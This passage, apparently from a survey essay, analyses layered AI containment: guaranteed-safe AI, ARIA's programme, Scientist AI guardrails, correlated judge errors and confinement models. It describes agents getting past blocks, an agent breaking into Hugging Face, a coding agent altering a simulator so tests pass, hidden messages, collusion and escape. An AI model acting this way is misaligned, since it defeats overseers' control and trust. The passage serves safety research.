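This tells us about the real world only if at least one model in *M* describes it accurately enough in the respects that matter for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate, which means including some possibilities that can't happen to avoid leaving out any that can.

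The payments assistant illustrates the drawback of over-approximation. Suppose the user has £1,300 in the bank on the 27th, expects their salary on the 28th and owes £900 in rent on the 1st. The specification requires that the rent always go through. The assistant proposes to pay the roofer £500, which would leave £800. If the world model includes only the salary arriving on time, the gatekeeper allows the payment. If the model also includes the salary arriving up to five days late, the gatekeeper blocks the payment, even though the salary would usually have arrived in time. Neither version helps if the employer goes bankrupt, unless the model includes that possibility.

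The payment cap could not express this rule, since £500 is within the cap. But the gatekeeper needs information about salaries and rent, while checking the cap requires only addition.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is more encouraging for systems that obey well-understood physics than for systems whose effects depend on how people behave.

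### The gatekeeper ARIA planned

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate this approach in a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned gatekeeper with three AI components. The first would help people model the relevant part of the world mathematically and define safety in terms of that model. The second would search for proofs that an autonomous system met the definition, and a separate, formally verified program would check those proofs. The third would train the autonomous system so that it was easier to verify.

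People would have to audit the world model, because every proof would depend on it. The programme aimed to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade countries to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

ARIA changed course before building the full gatekeeper. It announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to soon provide many of the necessary abilities.

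The programme's new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann says that the £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems because AI had advanced faster than expected and ARIA could no longer assume that developers would keep the riskiest models from the public. No containment layer can restrain a model that somebody runs outside it.

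The programme has mostly produced theory, tools and preparatory work so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven active theory projects and at least seven closed ones in September 2026. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had not yet named its chosen cybersecurity teams by early December. It was inviting more teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs, which a separate group would try to break.

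ARIA has not reported running a gatekeeper on a physical system. The programme runs until the end of 2027, but its revised plan no longer depends on producing one. The change is not evidence that the original design would have failed, since ARIA stopped funding one of the design's main parts before anyone could test it.

### Modelling biology and people

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build the necessary world models, and its supporters published a detailed reply in 2025. One disputed example is a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce anything dangerous. The critics argued that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated, and simulating it would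 also require accurate data about their initial state.

Supporters replied that the model needs to be sound, not precise. Without predicting how ill a virus would make somebody, a layer could refuse any sequence that might help a virus get into human cells, although this would also block some useful gene therapies.

This answers the demand for precision well, but the rule is sound only if it covers every route to harm. The critics had already mentioned another route, using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a cell. Writing the rule therefore brings back the problem of listing every possible failure.

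Another supporter suggested that a safety board could approve a list of sequences and that the machine should make only those. A machine can enforce this exactly, but the list is an ordinary allowlist, and the board has to make the difficult predictions.

Supporters conceded that the method isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains, where scientists understand the system well and individual differences tend to average out.

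One critic complained that advocates describe the method as suited to narrow, well-understood settings when asked whether it is feasible, but as essential for advanced AI when asked why it matters. The reply was that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage from uncontained AI systems. This is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper could contain a general-purpose assistant, since much of what such an assistant does is talk to people.

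Even where the world model is good, an AI system might hide messages in its answers. Supporters proposed that the verifier should require a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 delivery schedules were acceptable, the choice between them could convey ten bits. Requiring a unique answer deals with hidden messages more thoroughly than blocking channels one by one, but few everyday tasks have only one correct answer. An email asking a restaurant for a table, for example, can be worded in many acceptable ways.

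### Harm without a definition

The critics' other main objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

Supporters replied that a gatekeeper doesn't need a general definition, because people can specify which states the system must avoid in each use. An electricity grid, for example, must keep its frequency within certain limits. A version of Simplex makes the task easier still, because the layer only has to check that a backup controller could still recover after the next few steps.

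This reply works when people can agree on which states to avoid and a backup exists. For an assistant that writes emails, neither condition clearly holds. If it emails a stranger that a tenant is having chemotherapy, no later action can reliably make the stranger forget, so the earlier state can't be recovered.

The difficulty also arises with software, where the rules of the environment are fully explicit. One critic gave the example of a program that sends a series of normal requests to an old database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. A programmer can prove that the program itself behaves as intended, but proving that it never damages other people's systems would require a model of all those systems, including their undiscovered bugs.

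Ammann accepts part of this concern in the revised ARIA plan. As AI finds more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must still audit. The programme is developing ways for AI to help by pointing out hidden assumptions and generating counterexamples. A counterexample in which the salary arrives late might prompt the user to change the rule about rent. Someone would still have to judge whether the revised rule covers every case the user would care about.

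### Guarantees and estimates

Critics also argue that "guarantee" is the wrong word, citing the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software, but not the landing as a whole. One analysis attributed about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

The 2025 reply was that a guarantee can be probabilistic. A verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the world model can leave some quantities uncertain. A monitor can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they diverge.

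One critic responded that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need such a monitor. This objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the monitor helps only if the error shows up before serious harm occurs. In the rent example, a late salary would reveal the model's mistake, but possibly not until the day the rent payment failed.

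People relying on a proof must also know that it describes the actual machine they are using. Critics argued that checking this would require continual inspections, since a manufacturing defect or hidden modification could make the proof irrelevant. Supporters suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but accepted that the hardware itself would have to be trustworthy. Ammann still lists this as an open problem.

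The two sides also disagreed about how much AI could help. Critics expected it to help find proofs but saw little sign that it would produce good enough models of physical and biological systems in time. Supporters expected AI assistants to help experts write models too. ARIA's decision to rely on general progress in AI fits the supporters' optimism. ARIA has also moved towards cybersecurity and away from the physical systems that critics thought hardest to model, though it cites urgency and faster results, not difficulty with modelling.

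### A guardrail that is unsure what the rules mean

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and his colleagues have proposed a guardrail that doesn't need a single agreed definition of harm. It would use Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without acting in it or pursuing goals. Scientist AI uses Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to competing theories and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

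The theories can cover both how the world works and what a rule means. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the competing theories and *D* is the evidence, the estimated probability that action *a* is harmful is

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*Tᵢ* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *Tᵢ*).

The guardrail blocks the action if this exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose the guardrail assigns probabilities to three readings of "personal data" in the rule about emails to strangers: 30% that only names and numbers count, 60% that anything that could identify someone counts, and 10% that any news about a person counts. The sentence about the tenant breaks the rule under the second and third readings, so the estimated probability of a violation is 70%. The remark that "a neighbour has bought a new car", which doesn't reveal who the neighbour is, breaks the rule only under the third, so the estimate is 10%. With a threshold of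 20%, the guardrail blocks the first message and allows the second.

A fixed gate would have to apply one of the three readings to every case. The guardrail can instead be cautious where they disagree, which suits rules with an open texture. The right reading must still be on its list. If everyone overlooks a way of identifying people, such as by their writing style, the guardrail may confidently allow an email it should block. A more cautious version could base its decision on the worst theory that remains plausible instead of an average, but it would block more and still couldn't account for a missing theory.

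Ball and colleagues object that such a guardrail, like strong judges generally, would make the untrusted system unnecessary. They expect the guardrail to cost about as much to run as the system it oversees, and they note that Bengio and colleagues accept that it must be as intelligent as that system.

One possible answer is that finding a good plan can take much more work than checking one. An agent might consider thousands of plans before proposing one, and the guardrail would only have to assess that one. Scientist AI doesn't act, so it couldn't replace the agent on its own, but a short program could turn it into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best action and carrying out the answer. The objection is therefore strongest if checking takes nearly as much work as planning. Even then, it shows only that the untrusted system is unnecessary, which doesn't mean the guardrail fails.

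Ball and colleagues object to the plan to have one Scientist AI propose experiments and a more powerful one check that they are safe. They cite their theorem that even a stronger output filter can miss harmful answers. They add that if Scientist AI is trustworthy by design, it is unclear why a second system needs to check its proposals.

The theorem applies even to a guardrail with perfectly calibrated risk estimates, because calibration doesn't help it tell undetectably harmful proposals from safe ones. Suppose the guardrail estimates that 1% of a system's proposals are harmful in a way it can't detect. It must then assign every otherwise safe-looking proposal a risk of about 1%. If its threshold is 0.1%, it blocks them all, and if its threshold is 5%, it allows them all, including the harmful ones.

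Ball and colleagues also argue that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. A system that only predicts can't do that. People could run a small trial for it, as they do with new drugs, but someone would first have to judge whether the trial was safe.

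## Whether several incomplete layers add up to a complete one

Every kind of layer lets some harm through, so developers usually combine several. The payments assistant might run in a sandbox, send its requests through a gate that applies the cap and the approved list, and have a judge read its emails. An action then takes effect only if every layer allows it. If *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ are the harmful actions that each layer would allow on its own, the stack allows only

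*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ *M*₃,

the actions that appear in all three sets. A stack of leaky layers can therefore be complete, provided that no harmful action gets past all of them. One sound layer is enough to make the whole stack sound for its rule. For example, a judge that misreads every payment can't get the assistant past the cap. False blocks accumulate instead, because any layer can stop an action. Three layers that each wrongly stop a different 1% of permitted actions stop 3% between them.

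### Three meanings of independence

How much the sets overlap depends on whether the layers are independent, a word that people use in three ways.

A layer is independent of the model if it works no matter how the model behaves. The payment cap is independent in this sense, but a rule that allows any payment the assistant describes as urgent is not.

Two layers are statistically independent if learning that one has missed a dangerous action doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too.

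Layers are organisationally independent if different people build or run them, and neither group can overrule the other or cut its budget.

A stack can have one of these properties without the others. Two companies that run copies of the same judge are organisationally independent, but their judges make the same mistakes. A single developer can build a gate and a judge whose mistakes have little in common.

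### What the arithmetic assumes

Suppose that each of three layers misses 5% of dangerous actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to multiply the miss rates:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

This requires statistical independence. Now suppose that 2% of dangerous actions escape all three layers for a shared reason. Each layer still misses 5% in total, so it misses about 3.1% of the remaining 98%. If those other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

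0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031³ ≈ 0.02, or about 1 in 50.

That is 160 times worse, although each layer would score the same as before when tested alone. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely help, because the rate can't fall below 2%.

Layers built from the same specification can all fail because of the same gap in it. Suppose three companies each write a layer to enforce the assistant's three rules. None of the rules forbids hiding a phone number in the amounts of a series of payments, so all three layers allow it. Each layer works as specified, so testing it against the rules would not reveal the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes the same point about software, where checking a program against its specification does not reveal an error in the specification itself. Closing the gap requires changing the rules or adding a layer built from a different statement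 of what to prevent.

Layers can also miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any layer to recognise. Suppose each layer misses 41% of the hardest tenth of dangerous actions and 1% of the rest, which is still 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, all three layers miss about 7% of the hard actions (0.41³), or 1 in 145 of all dangerous actions. Ghanem uses a formula based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software reliability. Applied to two layers, it is

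P(both miss) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where *b* and *t* are the layers' chances of missing a given action, and E is the average over all dangerous actions. The covariance is positive if the actions that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a voter runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently.

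Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable, with 23 succeeding on more than 99.9% of inputs and six never failing. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

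The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson blamed misunderstandings that several programmers shared, not the specification, which they had improved after problems in an earlier experiment. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

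Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. A few failures came from an ambiguity about angles in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had also used but had not blamed for the faults they found.

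Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs to 131, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible trio of programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times. Each language also had exactly 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed, which suggests that voting removed most of the individual errors and left the shared ones. A containment stack has an advantage over a vote, because one layer that detects the danger is enough to stop the action.

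Developers can't easily confirm by testing that a stack's layers fail independently. To be 95% confident that a stack misses fewer than 1 in 8,000 dangerous actions, they would need to try about 24,000 representative ones without any getting past every layer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the far higher reliability that life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming independence.

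### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many stacks use several language models as judges, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using more accurate judges may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

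*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. A stack that blocks an action whenever any judge objects would make use of correct answers held by only a minority, but it would also produce many more false blocks.

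Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers about the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one.

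Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But a judge deciding what counts as personal data faces similar questions, and all the judges in a stack might choose a reading that the user would reject.

Choosing judges from different developers reduces this problem only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an error correlation of *ρ*:

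P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each miss 5% of cases and the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0.3, both miss about 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested detectors that read the internal activity of 15 open models as they processed true and false statements. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector that share rose slightly. A more accurate model may therefore be a better choice for the second layer than a less accurate one from a different family.

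### Mixing different kinds of layer

A gate and a judge work in such different ways that they might be expected to make different mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 dangerous actions, using several judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both in the test |
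|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules' misses were nearly independent of the judge's, while the two judges shared about half of their misses. A layer's score on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to the others. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but any three of the judges would already have caught the actions those rules added. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had missed.

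The result for rules and judges has two limits. First, developers had tuned or patched the rules using most of the test cases, and the rules missed 52.9% of cases from an unfamiliar field. In a separate test on a third party's cases, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and the greatest possible. Second, nobody was trying to get past the layers. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. An AI system that searches for gaps on its own raises the same problem.

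Different kinds of layer can also cover different routes to harm. The sandbox stops the assistant from contacting the bank directly, the cap limits transfers, and the judge checks emails for personal data. This is a strong reason to combine them, but multiplying their miss rates doesn't give the miss rate of the stack. Only the judge can stop the email about the tenant's chemotherapy, since the sandbox allows email and the cap concerns money. If the judge misses 5% of such emails, the whole stack misses 5% of them. A developer who wants to know how well a stack works has to count the layers that could stop each harm.

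### Weaknesses that come from training

Methods that make the model itself safer raise similar questions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider seven such methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. They point out that if ten methods each had a 10% chance of failing, all ten would fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

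Three of the methods are relatively cheap to use with today's models: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. In Dung and Mai's analysis, five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. One is that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

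Other combinations of methods share fewer failure conditions. One method has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that the model behaves well in training but generalizes poorly to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failures.

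A judge in a containment layer is a trained model, so it can inherit these weaknesses. If developers train the judge and the assistant in the same way, whatever makes the assistant misbehave may also make the judge overlook the misbehavior. Dung and Mai also list collusion, in which AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead. Neither problem affects a payment cap, because it relies on arithmetic rather than a trained model.

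### Catching one breach before the next

Layers can also give operators time to respond to a breach. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models AI confinement on the defences of a nuclear power plant. The four levels are a safe design, monitoring that shuts the system down at the first sign of trouble, isolation from the outside world, and measures to stop a system that has escaped. Where isolation has several layers, a breach of the first triggers a warning to shut the system down, and this warning may come before the next layer fails.

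Suppose a system has broken out of its sandbox and has a 5% chance of getting through the next barrier. If an alarm leads people to shut the system down in time in 80% of cases, the chance of a full escape falls to 1%. This requires the alarm to keep working after the sandbox fails, and the next barrier to hold long enough for people to respond. People don't have that time with a harmful payment, which can pass every layer in a fraction of a second.

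Disagreement between layers is another warning sign. If the judge blocks an email that the gate allowed, someone can check whether the gate's rules need changing. When both layers miss the same action, there is no disagreement to investigate. Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test can't reveal an error if the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

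Turchin lists about 30 confinement measures and calculates that, if each had a 90% chance of failing, all of them would fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). This assumes both the 90% figure and that the measures fail independently. The whole improvement comes from independence. If the measures always failed together, the chance of all of them failing would still be 90%. Even at a 4% risk per attempt, a system would have an even chance of having escaped at least once after 16 independent attempts.

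For this reason, Turchin recommends using a very capable system as few times as possible. Turchin thinks confinement might hold a system of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence, and that any containment will eventually fail if enough systems run for long enough. Containment also has limits that don't depend on the AI's intelligence. Measures built to catch a sudden revolt may not detect advice that does harm slowly over many years. Containment does not restrain AI that somebody else runs without it, and it may encourage its owners to take greater risks.

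### Who should hold the policy layer

Some researchers also want organisational independence. In *Biosecure-LLM Framework* (2026), Palmer, Potter and colleagues argue that regulators, government agencies or trusted third parties should hold the policy layer, which sets and enforces the rules on what a model may do. Their proposed framework checks each request and each answer against policies such as official lists of dangerous biological materials, and keeps a tamper-evident record of every intervention. These checks don't need access to the model's internal workings, so an organisation other than the developer could run them.

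The main argument for this is about incentives. Safety checks slow a product down and sometimes frustrate customers, so a developer that controls them is under pressure to relax them. After an incident, the same developer holds the evidence and decides what counts as compliance. Palmer and colleagues compare this to letting a pharmaceutical company approve its own drugs.

NASA already separates the two roles on its largest and riskiest software projects, where *SWE-141* requires independent verification with funding and management separate from the project's. A 1993 National Academies report on the Space Shuttle's software explains that this separation matters because tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when a project needs more of them.

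An outside body could stop a developer from raising a judge's blocking threshold to please customers, quietly dropping a rule, or hiding the record of a miss. It would not necessarily write better rules, because a regulator that has to define "personal data" faces the same unforeseen cases as a developer.

A separate organisation does not guarantee statistical independence either. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate staff, managers and budgets but still use the same AI model or train on the same public data. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by comparing how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If it misses 15% of the system's own errors but only 5% of the planted ones, the two are three times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

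The outside body would also depend on the developer for access. Like other layers, Palmer and colleagues' framework can't check what bypasses it, and a developer that controls the machines the model runs on could add a tool without connecting it to the layer.

Palmer and colleagues warn that AI companies have far more money, expertise and political access than a new regulator would. They use this to argue against letting companies control the policy layer, but the companies could use the same advantages to influence whoever does control it. The regulator might also block too much, since it would not lose customers by doing so. Palmer and colleagues report no test of how well their framework performs.

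If one regulator's rules replaced those of every developer, any gap in them would affect the whole industry. A regulator could avoid this by adding its own layer and leaving the developers' layers in place. If it decided independently what to prevent, its layer and a developer's might each stop harmful actions that the other allowed.

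## Whether a gap in the rules leads to failure

A gap in the rules does no harm by itself. Harm follows only if a system does something that the rules should have forbidden. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system to do so, because it searches for whatever scores best. Their argument has four premises:

1. The rules leave some harmful conduct open.
2. The system searches widely enough to find that conduct.
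3. By the system's own measure, that conduct scores better than harmless conduct.
4. Nothing else stops it.

Suppose the user asks the payments assistant to keep the bank balance as high as possible. Cancelling the home insurance would save the premium, and the assistant could do it by emailing the insurer, who is on the approved list. That email breaks none of the assistant's three rules, so the rules have a gap. But the assistant will cancel the policy only if it considers insurance when looking for ways to save money, and if its measure of success counts the saved premium but ignores the risk of a fire. Even then, the insurer may write to the user, who can reinstate the policy before a fire happens.

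The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July while pursuing a benchmark score seems to have met all four conditions. How often other systems will meet them depends mainly on how hard they search and what they search for.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the user discovers the cancellation and forbids emails to the insurer. The assistant still chooses plans that keep the balance high, so it picks the best remaining one, which will probably resemble the forbidden plan. It emails the bank to stop the direct debit, and the policy lapses anyway. If the user forbids that too, the assistant can write to the broker. Yudkowsky named this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy".

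Yudkowsky expects the pattern when three conditions hold: the system chooses actions for their consequences, the setting contains too many similar plans for anyone to describe them all, and the system lacks a full account of what people value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition because it has only nine squares, so a ban on playing in the centre has no loopholes. Chess doesn't meet the third because a program can check exactly whether a position is a win, and nobody has to keep correcting its idea of winning. People show the same pattern when a government outlaws a profitable practice and companies switch to one that barely complies.

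A related term, "patch-resistant", describes a problem that simple fixes only move somewhere else. The term reflects what people currently know how to do, so a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. The usual explanation for patch resistance is that picking out the plans people want takes a great deal of information, and a handful of bans supplies very little of it.

The best-known case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used in the early 1980s to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required players to hold back part of their tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as the tenders, so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but people had only used it in desperation. The organisers slowed the swap for the 1982 tournament. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed.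 In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

The Eurisko case applies only partly to a gate. The organisers changed how the game worked, which can create new options. Adding a prohibition to a gate only removes actions from the set it allows, so it never opens a new gap. However, the best remaining plan may be as harmful as the one just prohibited.

Today's agents sometimes behave like this without any sign of hostility. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The judge guarding the agent blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In another example, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

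An allowlist avoids much of this because it also blocks plans similar to a forbidden one. Stuart Armstrong, who studied Oracle AI, suggested another remedy, which is to have the system learn from the patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white ones. It then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and the owner adds a ban each time. A robot that looked for what the bans had in common might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases.

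This works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits, as it is with vases. It can fail when an unintended rule is simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain its experience more simply than any account of what those people want. Armstrong also asked whether a system could learn enough from patches without learning to manipulate the people who write them. A fixed gate can't generalise from its bans, so a containment layer would need a judge to do this, and the judge would sometimes be wrong.

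### What an incomplete objective costs

The argument's third premise, that harmful conduct scores better, has some mathematical support. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective covers only *J* of the *L* attributes of the world that a person values. The person is better off with more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

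One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system does best by raising both to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero. Its score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total the designers care about falls from 20 to about 14.1.

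The general theorem is stronger. If the robot keeps optimising an incomplete objective, it will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level, however low, under two conditions. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches, but it assumes that the robot continues until it has done as well as it can.

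The theorem is about objectives, whereas a containment layer supplies constraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect the two by considering a robot that must leave unchanged every attribute not included in its objective. The loss then disappears, because anything that raises the robot's score also benefits the person. They add that this constraint is hard to impose when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown.

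A real layer would protect some of these attributes and miss others. Holding an attribute fixed removes it from the problem, but the theorem still applies to the rest, and to that extent it carries over to constraints. If even one valued attribute is neither in the objective nor protected by the layer, and it can fall far enough, unlimited optimisation will still sacrifice it.

It also suggests that a layer can usefully set a floor, because the loss is unlimited only if something can fall without limit. For example, a gate could refuse any transfer that would take the balance below £2,000. Like the payment cap, a floor works only for things a machine can count, so it can protect the user's savings but not their friendships.

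People can also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps redirecting the robot towards what currently matters most can continue to gain if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may be as wasteful as possible, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

### How much information a safe objective needs

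Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make its objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a system acting at random would achieve. The danger comes from competence, since random behaviour counts as fairly safe (an untrained robot, for example, mostly falls over).

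Their lower bound on the information, in bits, has the form

bits ≥ *D*(*t*, *u*) / *p*.

Here *t* is the safety threshold, and *u* is slightly above the value that would result from optimising an objective unrelated to what people want. *D* is a standard measure of how far apart *t* and *u* are, and *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. If *p* is small, the designer has to supply many safe alternatives, because most of them will be unattainable.

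With a threshold of 0.5, *u* = 0.01 and *p* of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far greater. They think a single outcome, such as everything that will happen to a company's software, might take terabytes to describe, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these rough guesses about scale. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be very large.

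In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues grant that people can patch almost any single failure once they have identified it, and that most known cases of systems gaming their objectives have been harmless. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

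They also prove a more hopeful result, that an objective carrying very little information can still produce better-than-random behaviour if the system optimises it only weakly. Optimising a flawed objective helps at first and does damage later, so limiting a system's capabilities can make it both safer and more useful.

### Piling up constraints

In arguments about AI risk, one person often proposes constraints and another finds a way around each one, until the first gives up. In *Chaining the evil genie*, titotal (2022) objects that the second person's case relies on the assumption that the chance of a takeover stays high however many constraints there are, which titotal calls the "unbeatability hypothesis". If each constraint instead lowers the chance, adding more is ordinary debugging.

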